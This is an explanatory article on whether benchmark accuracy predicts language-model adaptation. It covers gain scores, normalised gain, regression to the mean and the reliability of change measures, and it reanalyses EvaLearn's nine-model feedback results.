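# Does benchmark accuracy predict how well language models adapt to new tasks?

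## Static scores, adaptation and how each is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text a user supplies (the prompt). The continuation can be an answer to a question, code or a move in a game. Developers and buyers compare these models mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as curated selections of questions and answers. Two models with similar scores may still differ in how well they do a task that neither has seen, even after the same examples, instructions or practice. This possibility matters to anyone who is choosing a model for unusual work or who takes a high score as a sign that a model learns quickly. Most benchmarks don't directly measure how well a model adapts, because they give the model nothing to learn from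 during the test.

### What a static benchmark measures

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). The testing software takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model gets no feedback, and each question is presented independently, so the order doesn't matter. The final score is the model's average accuracy, and random guessing would score about 25%.

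Static accuracy is the share of separate test questions a model answers correctly with no chance to learn between them. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining, the long first stage of training, on general text. A static score therefore largely reflects what a model has already learned, and how well it predicts future learning is an open question.

### Ways to adapt

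A model adapts to a task when examples, instructions, feedback, attempts or training on that task change its performance. Models adapt in five main ways.

- Examples in the prompt: a user pastes in three customer complaints already sorted by type, then a fourth for the model to sort.
- Written rules: the prompt contains the rulebook of an invented card game and asks for a legal move.
- Feedback on earlier answers: in the benchmark *EvaLearn* (2025), a model works through seven related problems in a row and, before each new one, sees its earlier solutions with detailed comments on them.
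- Repeated attempts in an environment: Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, have models replay text games with hidden rules, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not.
- Fine-tuning: a hospital trains a model further on thousands of its own labelled discharge notes.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. The other routes normally leave the weights unchanged and put new material in the prompt, which makes them forms of in-context learning. Some researchers use that term more narrowly. *CL-bench* (2026) reserves it for learning a pattern from examples, and uses "context learning" for absorbing new knowledge from a supplied text. The wider usage, covering any adaptation from the prompt, is more convenient for comparing the routes. When a model gets repeated attempts,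 how well it adapts also depends heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model's actions and controls what information carries over from one attempt to the next.

A model can learn from an instructor, from a written summary of the rules or from its own past games, and *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) treats these separately. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 text games, one model won 18 games without the written rules and 69 with them. It could evidently play the games but had trouble finding out how they worked. A test that supplies the rules could therefore easily rank the same models differently from one that withholds them.

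Static accuracy and adaptation also overlap, because many standard scores come from prompts that contain worked examples. Researchers call this few-shot testing, and they call it zero-shot testing when the prompt has only an instruction. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, print the question about the list from 25 to 100, with its answer, as the first of two solved examples above an unsolved problem, and their full procedure allows up to five. For the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the examples raised MMLU accuracy from about 37.7% to 43.9%, so about six points of a supposedly static score came from adaptation. The number of examples still varies between benchmarks. For 41 models, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) lists scores that include MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with five examples and GPQA-Diamond,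 a set of difficult science questions, with none.

It is unclear what a model gains from such examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, points out that an instruction alone can leave the expected format unclear even to a person. Some of the improvement may therefore come only from showing the model what kind of answer is expected. The paper also leaves open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. A poor few-shot score is ambiguous too, because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, a model can fail for lack of subject knowledge however well it learns from demonstrations. Brown and colleagues place zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts and fine-tuning on a single spectrum, according to how much task-specific data each uses. MMLU is near the low end,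 since every question in a subject comes with the same few examples and the model carries nothing over from one question to the next.

### Starting level, final level and gain

Measuring adaptation requires at least two scores on the same task. The starting level is the model's score before any experience of the task, and the final level is its score after a stated amount of experience. Gain is the final level minus the starting level, in percentage points. For example, a model that sorts 40% of a firm's complaints correctly when given only an instruction, and 65% after ten examples, has a gain of 25 points.

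A learning curve plots performance against experience at every step, and its slope is the rate of improvement. For the complaints, that rate is 2.5 points per example if the rise was steady. A model that jumps to 65% after two examples and then stays there has the same gain as one that needs all ten, but it learns much faster. A model can also have the highest final level without the largest gain, partly for arithmetic reasons.

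Published tests apply these definitions in different ways. Li and colleagues subtract the average score of a model's first few attempts from that of its last few, using two of each in five-attempt games and three in ten-attempt games. Averaging reduces noise, but the early average includes second and sometimes third attempts, so the method understates the gain of a model that learns nearly everything from one failure. *EvaLearn* fits a straight line to accuracy across the seven positions in its sequences. Each position holds a different problem, but averaging over 182 sequences reduces the effect of where the hard ones fall. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) run the same model over the same rounds with and without accumulated experience. An easy round therefore raises both scores equally, and of these designs, theirs comes closest to isolating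 the effect of experience.

### What a correlation can show

Much of the evidence on whether static accuracy predicts adaptation consists of two columns of numbers with one row per model. Pearson's correlation coefficient, written $r$, measures how nearly the points fall on a straight line when one column is plotted against the other. For each model, take its distance from the average of each column, in units of that column's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance). Multiply the two distances, and average the products over all $n$ models:

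$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}\right)$$

A model raises $r$ if it is above average in both columns or below average in both, and lowers it if it is above average in one and below average in the other. $r$ ranges from 1 (a perfect rising line) through 0 (no linear relation) to -1 (a perfect falling line). *Cooperative Profiles* reports an $r$ of 0.87 between MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, so the researchers dropped GPQA-Diamond from their analysis as largely redundant. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in one column that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, here about 76%.

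Two static tests can agree that closely and still not predict adaptation. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' scores on static tests of handling long texts with their scores on tasks that require acting over many steps, and found consistently weak correlations. This is suggestive, but acting over many steps is not the same as improving with experience. With only ten models, a simple correlation ($r$) also has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a study of this size can easily miss a moderate relation.

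Someone choosing between models may care only about their order. Rank correlation measures agreement between two orderings, again from -1 to 1. Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and computes Pearson's coefficient on the ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs in the same order on both tests, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 4 after practice on a new task, five of the six pairs keep their order and one flips, so tau is (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67. Rho for the same ranks is 0.8, so a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another. Both measures ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a swap between models half a point apart counts as much as a swap between models thirty points apart.

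Two measures can also rise together because something else drives both. Larger models with more training tend to do better at most things, and that alone could make static accuracy and final level agree. Partial correlation is the correlation left between two measures after a third has been accounted for. The analyst predicts each measure from the third with a straight line, then correlates the leftovers:

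$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If static accuracy ($x$) and final level ($y$) each correlate at 0.9 with training compute ($z$), and at 0.81 with each other, the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$ controlling for $z$ is exactly zero. A buyer who knows only the benchmark score could still use it to predict final level, but a researcher would conclude that it gives no information about learning beyond the scale of training.

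### Static and dynamic tests of intelligence

The distinction is older than language models. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observed that most standard intelligence tests for people are static, because they pose one-off problems and do not directly measure how well someone learns and adapts over time. In a dynamic test, the tester gives feedback after each attempt and sees whether the person does better on the next problem. Educational psychologists had worked on such tests for decades, following Lev Vygotsky's distinction between what a pupil can do alone and with help. Legg and Hutter list repeatability as a virtue of an ordinary test, meaning that a person should not do much better on retaking it soon afterwards, whereas a dynamic test is designed to measure improvement.

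Legg and Hutter noted that someone who learns well should have learned a lot, which a static test should detect. But they added that a person with a great capacity to learn may know little for lack of education, and that it would be a mistake to class that person as unintelligent. This second point applies, if anything, more strongly to language models, whose education is the training data their developers choose. Two models can reach the same score in very different ways, one of them through heavy training on material that resembles the test. Dynamic tests of people have remained uncommon because they cost more and leave room for the tester's bias. Legg and Hutter expected that a test for machines could avoid both problems by automating the tester, as benchmarks such as *EvaLearn* and *Learn2Play Bench* now do.

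In the 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", the AI researcher François Chollet went further, arguing that skill at any one task depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. A developer with unlimited training data can therefore give a system as much skill as desired without making it any better at handling something new. Chollet defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", wording that ARC Prize still uses for its benchmarks. On this view, a system that needs a hundred times the practice to reach a given skill is less intelligent, other things being equal. The definition takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks lay from that experience. Static accuracy reflects none of these factors. Gain after a fixed amount of practice is closer to Chollet's definition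 but still leaves out prior knowledge, and Wang and colleagues note that comparisons between language models usually place no limit on how much task-relevant training data went into them.

Two papers question the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Neither objection affects whether benchmark accuracy predicts adaptation, because that can be tested without defining intelligence.

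### Three possible answers

Static accuracy may be a good proxy for adaptation, as Legg and Hutter's first thought implies. Human testing gives this some support, since the usual intelligence tests are static yet predict later academic performance. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the difference between individuals. If language models also differ mainly along one such dimension, and their ability to adapt varies along it too, then an ordinary leaderboard already ranks models by how well they will adapt to new tasks.

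Learning may instead be a separate ability. *EvaLearn* reports that its measures of learning do not correlate strongly with static ability, and that models with better static scores show no clear advantage in learning across all its tasks. It tested only nine models, which is weak evidence for such a general claim. If the claim holds, buyers would have to test adaptation directly, and developers could raise benchmark scores without producing models that learn better.

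The answer may depend on what one measures and how new the task is. In Li and colleagues' games, the model with the highest average score was not the one that improved most, so even within one experiment, which model comes out ahead depends on the measure. They also point out that a model that improves on a familiar task may only be recovering knowledge from its pretraining. Static accuracy measures much of the same knowledge, so it could predict final performance well on familiar tasks but predict gains poorly in a game whose rules nobody had written down.

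## Why final level and gain give different answers

Whether static accuracy predicts adaptation depends on whether we measure adaptation by final level or by gain. Suppose three models sort a batch of customer complaints, read the same worked examples, and then sort a new batch.

| Model | Starting level | Final level | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 10 | 0.5 |
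| B | 60% | 76% | 16 | 0.4 |
| C | 40% | 58% | 18 | 0.3 |

The models rank A, B, C by final level, as they did by starting level, but C, B, A by gain. The last column divides each gain by the points the model could still gain (20 for A, 60 for C), and A ranks first again. Starting level correlates at 0.997 with final level, -0.96 with gain, and exactly 1 with the share of available points gained. A firm that will supply the examples anyway should choose A, because it sorts best at the end. A researcher who wants to know which model got the most out of the examples must first decide whether a ten-point gain from 80% is worth more or less than an eighteen-point gain from 40%.

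### Gain as a share of the room left

Physics teachers call the measure in the last column normalised gain. If $X$ is the starting level and $Y$ the final level, both in per cent, it is

$$g=\frac{Y-X}{100-X}$$

Normalised gain is the net share of the original errors that the learner has eliminated, which is half for model A and three in ten for model C. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used it to compare 62 introductory physics courses, whose 6,542 students took a test of mechanics concepts before and after. A course's average starting score correlated at 0.55 with its average final score, at -0.49 with its gain and at 0.02 with its normalised gain. Depending on the measure, an analyst could therefore conclude that better-prepared classes finish ahead, that they learn less, or that preparation makes no difference.

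Hake took the correlation of 0.02 as a reason to trust normalised gain, because he was comparing teaching methods across classes with very different preparation. The 48 courses that made substantial use of discussion and immediate feedback had an average normalised gain of 0.48, against 0.23 for 14 traditional courses. But the formula doesn't guarantee a correlation near zero, as the three invented models show. Halving the errors also gives the same normalised gain from 80% as from 40%, although the last few errors may be on the hardest questions. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score produce large differences in normalised gain. A model that goes from 95% to 97% has a normalised gain of 0.4, and one that slips from 95% to 94% has -0.2, yet on a 100-question test their final scores differ by three answers.

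### Why starting level and gain often move in opposite directions

The reversal in the table follows from simple algebra. Let $r$ be the correlation between starting and final level, and let $s_X$ and $s_Y$ be their standard deviations across models. The covariance of two measures is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. For starting level and gain it is

$$\operatorname{cov}(X,\,Y-X)=\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)-\operatorname{var}(X)=r\,s_X s_Y-s_X^2$$

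The standard deviation of the gain is $\sqrt{s_X^2+s_Y^2-2r\,s_X s_Y}$. Dividing the covariance by this and by $s_X$ gives the correlation:

$$\operatorname{corr}(X,\,Y-X)=\frac{r\,s_Y-s_X}{\sqrt{s_X^2+s_Y^2-2r\,s_X s_Y}}$$

The correlation is negative whenever $r\,s_Y$ is less than $s_X$, even if $r$ is close to 1. For the invented models, $s_X$ is 16.3 points and $r\,s_Y$ is 13.1. The models kept their order, but their scores moved closer together, which is enough to make the correlation strongly negative.

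Equivalently, the condition holds when each extra point of starting level goes with less than one extra point of final level. In the example, it goes with 0.8 of a point. Stroke researchers have argued at length about this arithmetic because of a proposed rule that most patients recover about 70% of the movement they could regain, which amounts to a fixed normalised gain. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that the slope of gain against room left is always 1 minus the slope of final score against starting score. For the invented models, these slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the same line describes both strong models staying ahead and weak models catching up.

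Zero is also the wrong baseline for judging whether starting level and gain are related. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) considers the case where starting and final scores are unrelated and equally spread out. The formula then gives a correlation of -0.71 between starting score and gain, because a high starting score is likely to be followed by a lower final one, and a low starting score by a higher one. If the final scores have only 0.4 times the spread of the starting scores, the correlation with gain is -0.93 when $r$, the correlation between starting and final scores, is 0, and -0.96 when $r$ is 0.9. A strong negative correlation with gain is therefore almost no indication of whether starting level predicts final level.

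The correlation can also be positive if the models' scores spread out enough as they learn, which is quite likely on a task that is new to all of them. If every model starts close to zero, $s_X$ is tiny, the formula reduces to roughly $r$, and gain and final level are almost equal. The choice between gain and final level matters most on familiar tasks, where models start far apart.

### Ceilings and earlier learning

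Because scores can't exceed 100%, a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points, while one that starts at 40% can gain up to sixty. When most models improve, their final scores bunch together near the top and $s_Y$ shrinks. *Recovery after stroke*, a critique of the 70% rule, points out that a ceiling and general improvement can produce a strong but spurious correlation between starting score and gain, even without measurement error.

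This problem arose in *Right hemisphere atrophy rate associates with naming recovery*, a study of 62 stroke patients. Patients with larger strokes seemed to recover more of their ability to name objects (correlation 0.41). The researchers then removed the patients who had scored 25 or more on a 30-item test at the start and so had little room to improve. The correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, but with only 34 patients left, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relation.

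Goldsmith and colleagues accept the danger of ceilings but doubt that such correlations are always worthless. They rely on an argument by the medical statistician P. D. Oldham that if final scores are less spread out than starting scores, something must have narrowed the spread. Weak learners may have caught up, or the ceiling may have held down the top scores, and we can't tell which from the two correlations alone. A harder test can help if even the best model finishes well short of full marks, because every model then has room to improve its score.

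An able learner may also gain little because they have already learned what others still have to learn, and this would be true even on a test with no ceiling. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, discuss experiments in which people practised tasks that need physical coordination. Scores on the first few trials correlated with general cognitive ability, but the correlation weakened later. This was usually taken to mean that cognitive ability matters only early in practice, but Cronbach and Furby suggest that the quickest people had already understood the task, while slower people had yet to do so and gained from it later. They apply the same reasoning to studies that found almost no relation between children's mental age and its later growth. Able children may learn new material faster, but they have also already picked up useful techniques that the others are about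 to acquire, and the two effects can cancel.

This seems to describe many tests of language models. A strong model may work out what a task requires from the instruction alone, so ten worked examples add little. Its small gain then partly reflects how much it had learned before the first measurement.

### Noise in the starting score

Random error in the first measurement also pushes the correlation between starting score and gain downward across models. Suppose a model whose true level is 60% happens to score 64%. Examples then raise its true level to 70%, and it scores 70%. Its measured gain is six points, although it really improved by ten. The four-point error raised its starting score and lowered its gain by the same amount.

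The same process produces regression to the mean. The top models on a first test include more lucky ones than unlucky ones, so as a group they tend to do less well on a second test, relative to the rest, and the bottom models tend to do better. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials of blood-pressure drugs that seemed to work best in the patients with the highest initial pressure. The pattern disappeared when researchers used more suitable statistics.

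Even modest noise can make starting score and gain appear negatively related when starting level has no bearing on improvement. Suppose the true starting levels of a group of models have a standard deviation of ten points, every model truly gains the same amount, and each score has an independent error of about three points. (A fresh set of 250 questions gives roughly that error for a model that gets 60% of them right.) The observed correlation between starting score and gain is then -0.20.

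Larger errors in the first score can reverse the sign of its correlation with gain. Chiolero and colleagues simulated the growth of 500 children, setting a true correlation of 0.6 between a child's body mass index at age five and its later increase. In one version, measurement error accounted for half the variation in the first reading. With those settings, the expected correlation between the first reading and the observed increase is about -0.2. Noise in the final score weakens any correlation by making gains more erratic, but doesn't push it in a particular direction.

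The remedy is to measure the starting level twice, on separate questions or in separate runs. One measurement serves to calculate the gain and the other to predict it, so the same piece of luck no longer enters both. In the simulations of Chiolero and colleagues this helped, but the estimates still fell short of the true correlation, because the second measurement contains noise of its own. A correction due to Blomqvist removes the rest if the analyst knows $k$, the share of the variation in starting scores that is error. It replaces the raw slope $b$ of gain against starting score with

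$$b_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{b+k}{1-k}$$

For the group of models with three-point errors, $b$ is -0.083 and $k$ is 0.083, so the corrected slope is zero, as it should be. If the value of $k$ is wrong, the corrected slope will be wrong too. With more than two measurements per learner, researchers can instead fit a learning curve, which estimates each learner's starting point and rate of change together.

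Repeating the first measurement is much easier with language models than with people, because a model with unchanged weights and an empty prompt has no memory of the first test. Repeated runs on the same questions average out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions were on the test, so a second set of questions is safer.

### How reliable a gain is

Reliability is the correlation between a measure and an independent repetition of it. Two highly reliable scores can have an unreliable difference. When the starting and final scores are equally spread out and their errors are independent, the reliability of the gain is

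$$\text{reliability of gain}=\frac{\text{mean reliability of the two scores}-r}{1-r}$$

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.95 and their scores correlate at 0.88, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of (0.95 - 0.88)/(1 - 0.88), or about 0.58. Of the variation in each score, 0.88 is common to both and disappears in the subtraction, leaving 0.07 of real difference and 0.05 of error. As the correlation between starting and final level rises, the real difference shrinks and noise makes up a larger share of the variation in the gain.

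With this much noise, even an error-free benchmark that perfectly tracked the true gains would correlate with the observed gains at only 0.76, the square root of 0.58. The limit for final level is 0.97. A weak correlation between static accuracy and learning, like the one *EvaLearn* reports, could therefore come partly from noisy measures of learning. Researchers who find one should report how reliable the gains were.

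Cronbach and Furby concluded that researchers seldom have a good use for gain scores, even corrected ones. Their conclusion influenced psychologists for decades, but later researchers have challenged it on several grounds. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, object that the usual formula for the reliability of a gain assumes that starting and final scores have equal spreads and equal reliabilities, which is the least favourable case for gain scores. An effective treatment often changes the spread. If the final scores in the example were twice as spread out as the starting scores, with the same reliabilities and correlation, the reliability of the gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.83.

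Williams and Zimmerman add that errors on the two tests are often positively correlated, and such errors partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. This is a reason to test a language model on the same questions before and after practice, since an unusually easy set then raises both scores. But the model may memorise answers if the questions or their solutions appear in the practice material.

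Taking more measurements also makes gains more reliable. *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, from the Harvard Graduate School of Education, summarises the statistician John Willett's work on how much reliability improves when researchers add one or two measurements to the usual two. Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018) argue in *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores* that gains have a poor reputation because people confuse change within a person with differences in change between people. If every model gained twenty points, the reliability of the gains would be zero, because the models' true gains would not differ. But we could still know the average gain very precisely. Low reliability is a much bigger problem for ranking models by gain than for finding out whether practice works.

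### When the benchmark is a separate test

So far, starting level has been the predictor. In most comparisons, static accuracy comes from a general benchmark such as MMLU, and the models then adapt to some other task. Luck on the benchmark no longer enters the gain, which removes one source of bias. The difference in spreads still matters. If $S$ is the benchmark score, its correlation with gain is

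$$\operatorname{corr}(S,\,Y-X)=\frac{r_{SY}\,s_Y-r_{SX}\,s_X}{\sqrt{s_X^2+s_Y^2-2r_{XY}\,s_X s_Y}}$$

where $r_{SX}$ and $r_{SY}$ are the benchmark's correlations with starting and final level, and $r_{XY}$ is the correlation between those two levels.

Suppose benchmark scores, task scores before practice and task scores after practice all correlate with one another at 0.9. If practice narrows the spread of task scores from 15 points to 12, the benchmark's correlation with gain is -0.40. If practice widens the spread from 15 points to 18, that correlation is 0.34. The benchmark predicts final level equally well in both cases.

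Cronbach and Furby advise researchers to ask instead what distinguishes learners who finish higher from others who started at the same level. In the example, the partial correlation between benchmark score and final level, controlling for starting level, is 0.47. So the benchmark correlates strongly and positively with final level, negatively with gain, and moderately and positively with final level among models that start equal. The last correlation is the most relevant of the three for someone who uses a benchmark to judge learning potential, because it leaves out any advantage that was already visible on the task.

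Controlling for the starting score can still mislead, because that score is noisy. If two models both start at 60% on a new task and one has a much higher benchmark score, that model is more likely to have been unlucky on the starting test. It may then finish higher without having learned more. Cronbach and Furby therefore recommend estimating each learner's true starting level from everything known about the learner beforehand.

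A related shortcut is residual gain, the difference between a learner's final score and the score that its starting level predicted. It identifies learners who did better than expected, but it can't show whether starting level predicts learning, because the calculation forces the correlation between residual gain and starting level to zero. Cronbach and Furby also note that it discards some real change. In *Understanding Correlates of Change by Modeling Individual Differences in Growth*, Rogosa and Willett (1985) found that correlating residual gain with learners' characteristics is a poor way to find out who grows faster.

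### A learning score that hardly differed between models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an influential early study of in-context learning, shows how much a difference score can hide. The paper measures how much better a model predicts text when it has seen more of it. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The paper defines the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts.

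Early in training, the improvement between the two positions was less than 0.15 nats. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, which means that the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Further training barely changed the improvement, and it was roughly the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Only single-layer models never showed this rise. The improvement could therefore separate models with a basic ability to use earlier text from models without it, but it couldn't rank the models that had this ability.

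The larger models nevertheless predicted better at every position. Most of their lead appeared within the first ten tokens, well before the first position used in the score. Suppose a small model has a loss of 4.0 nats at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, while a large one has 3.0 and 2.6. Both improve by 0.4 nats, so subtracting one loss from the other removes the large model's one-nat lead. Comparing other positions changed the results little, and with some choices the small models scored slightly higher.

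The score leaves out the lead that large models already have by token 50, and that lead could also come from adaptation. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models extract a lot of information from the first few words, which would be very fast in-context learning. They also suggest that large models may know more about the world and so need less information from the text, which would be prior knowledge. The score can't distinguish between these explanations because it only measures improvement after token 50.

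Equal reductions in loss may not be equal achievements either. Olsson and colleagues think a given reduction is probably harder to achieve when the loss is already low. The comparison also depends on the unit. In the invented example, the small model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 1.8% to 2.7%, and the large model's from 5.0% to 7.4%. The gains are identical in nats, but the large model's is more than twice as big in percentage points. Normalised gain wouldn't resolve this, because it requires a known best possible score, and text always contains some unpredictability that no model can remove.

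## Tests that supply related problems, teaching or experience

Since 2025, several research groups have built tests that give a model feedback, advice or a record of earlier attempts before it tries again. Most of these tests show more clearly how well a model performs with the help than how much the help improved its performance.

### Feedback on related problems

*EvaLearn*, from ByteDance's Seed research group and Fudan University, contains 648 problems arranged in 182 sequences. Each sequence has seven problems of one type: summarising, classifying, extracting information from a text, logical reasoning, mathematics or "sequential reasoning", such as following directions through a maze. One logic sequence consists of sliding-tile puzzles with different grids, symbols and starting positions. The order within a sequence is random, so later problems aren't systematically harder, and each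 problem appears in about two sequences. Annotators wrote a marking guide for every problem, and GPT-4o used it to mark the answers. In human checks, this marking was more than 95% accurate for every task type.

The nine models worked under four conditions:

- No examples: the model sees each problem on its own, as on an ordinary zero-shot benchmark.
- Fixed examples: the same three solved problems come before every problem of a given type.
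- Demonstrations: the prompt contains all earlier problems in the sequence, with correct answers.
- Feedback: the prompt contains the earlier problems and solutions, the marking guides, and the judge's comments on the model's own answers.

The table gives overall accuracy, in per cent, under three of these conditions. Gain is accuracy with feedback minus accuracy with no examples.

| Model | No examples | Three fixed examples | Feedback | Gain |
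|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1 | 51.4 | 51.6 | -5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 41.9 | 46.4 | -9.3 |
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 41.5 | -2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.9 | 32.7 | 0.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3 | 25.7 | 31.2 | -0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 31.2 | 30.6 | 37.4 | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 1.7 |

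With feedback, the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers), fell from 55.7% to 46.4%, while that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28.4% to 35.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, rose from 54.3% to 64.8% and overtook the two models that had scored higher without feedback. With 648 problems, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the scores of GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-Pro were effectively unchanged.

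The effect of feedback also depended on the task. Seven of the nine models improved in mathematics, where GPT-4o went from 43.3% to 61.3%, and six improved in classification, but seven did worse in summarisation. *EvaLearn* suggests that mathematics and classification have clear steps that feedback can correct, whereas summarising depends more on skills from pretraining. But five models had already scored above 80% on summarisation with no examples, which left them less room to improve. Summarisation also has only 60 problems, so one answer is worth 1.7 points, and several of the losses amount to one or two answers. Logical reasoning, with 360 problems, affects the overall scores much more than any other task.

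### What the five measures capture

*EvaLearn* scores each model's learning in five ways:

- overall accuracy across the seven positions;
- the slope of a straight line through accuracy at each position;
- the average position of the first correct answer, counted as 8 if there is none;
- the average length of the longest run of correct answers;
- accuracy after a warm-up, leaving out the first few problems.

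Only the slope compares a model's later performance with its earlier performance. The other four also reward a model for what it could do before the sequence began. The position of the first correct answer is an example. If a model answers each problem correctly with probability $p$ and never improves, its expected first success comes at position

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^8}{p}$$

With o3-mini's accuracy on each task type, this formula gives an average of 1.58 over the 182 sequences. The reported figure for o3-mini is 1.57, so the measure can't distinguish it from a model that was equally accurate throughout and learned nothing. The slides for the conference version of *EvaLearn* add a sixth measure, which is meant to discount what a model already knew.

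Overall accuracy has a different problem as a measure of final level, because it includes the first position, where the model hasn't yet seen any feedback. If a model improved by 14 points after seeing one marked answer and then stayed there, the table would show a gain of only 12 points. If it improved gradually, its level on the seventh problem would exceed the average by even more.

The slope can also fail to reflect a gain. On sequential reasoning, the ordinary version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16.3 points higher with feedback than without examples, but *EvaLearn* found a meaningful upward slope only for the Thinking version. The ordinary version's improvement must have come mostly at the start of the sequences, perhaps from one marked answer or from the different prompt.

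### How strongly starting level predicts the rest

*EvaLearn* concludes that learning ability is "not strongly correlated with static performance", and supports this by comparing individual models. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking and GPT-4o both scored 31.7% on sequential reasoning with no examples, but Claude gained 14.5 points from feedback and GPT-4o gained 0.5. Such pairs show that models with equal scores can differ in how much they learn, but they don't show how strongly static performance and learning ability are correlated across all nine models.

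For a more direct test, we calculated correlations ourselves from the overall scores in the table. Starting level (accuracy with no examples) correlates at 0.88 with final level (accuracy with feedback) and at -0.40 with gain. If we treat the nine models as a random sample from a larger population, the 95% intervals are 0.51 to 0.97 for the first correlation and -0.84 to 0.36 for the second.

If learning ability means the level a model reaches with feedback, the claim is wrong, because 30 of the 36 pairs of models keep their starting order (Kendall's tau = 0.67). If it means the gain from feedback, the claim may be right, but nine models are too few to establish it. The true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. Noise in the starting scores explains little of the observed negative correlation, because the error is about two points and the scores have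 a standard deviation of 13 points.

Removing a single model can also change the correlation between starting level and gain. It is -0.85 without o3-mini, which would suggest that strong models learn much less from feedback, but -0.17 without DeepSeek-R1, which would suggest that starting level hardly matters for gain. The correlation between starting level and final level stays above 0.9 in both cases. If each of the six task types counts equally, so that logic tasks no longer dominate, starting level correlates at 0.85 with final level and -0.63 with gain.

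### Models that do worse with examples

The fixed-example condition suggests that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell for some reason other than a failure to learn from feedback. It fell by 13.8 points when the prompt included three solved problems, with no sequence or comments, and by 9.3 points when the model received feedback on a sequence. Feedback therefore improved R1's accuracy by 4.5 points relative to the fixed examples, the same gain as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Eight of the nine models did better with feedback than with fixed examples, although Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro gained only 0.2 points.

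Accuracy with three fixed examples correlates at 0.98 with accuracy under feedback (95% interval 0.90 to 1.00). An ordinary few-shot score on the same kind of task therefore predicted the final level almost perfectly, and better than the zero-shot score did. This is partly because a few-shot score already includes some adaptation, along with any difficulty a model has with examples. It also measures performance on the same task, unlike a general benchmark such as MMLU.

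Wang and colleagues also found that R1 did worse with experience when they tested it on Who is Undercover, a word game in which one player has a different secret word from everyone else. R1 won 25% of its games with no strategy, none with a strategy drawn from its own experience, and 20% with one written by people. The paper notes that R1's developers had reported that few-shot prompts also made it perform worse, and had recommended giving it only the problem. OpenAI's o1 won 30% with no strategy, 20% with its own and 40% with the human one, so it could use advice that it had failed to work out for itself.

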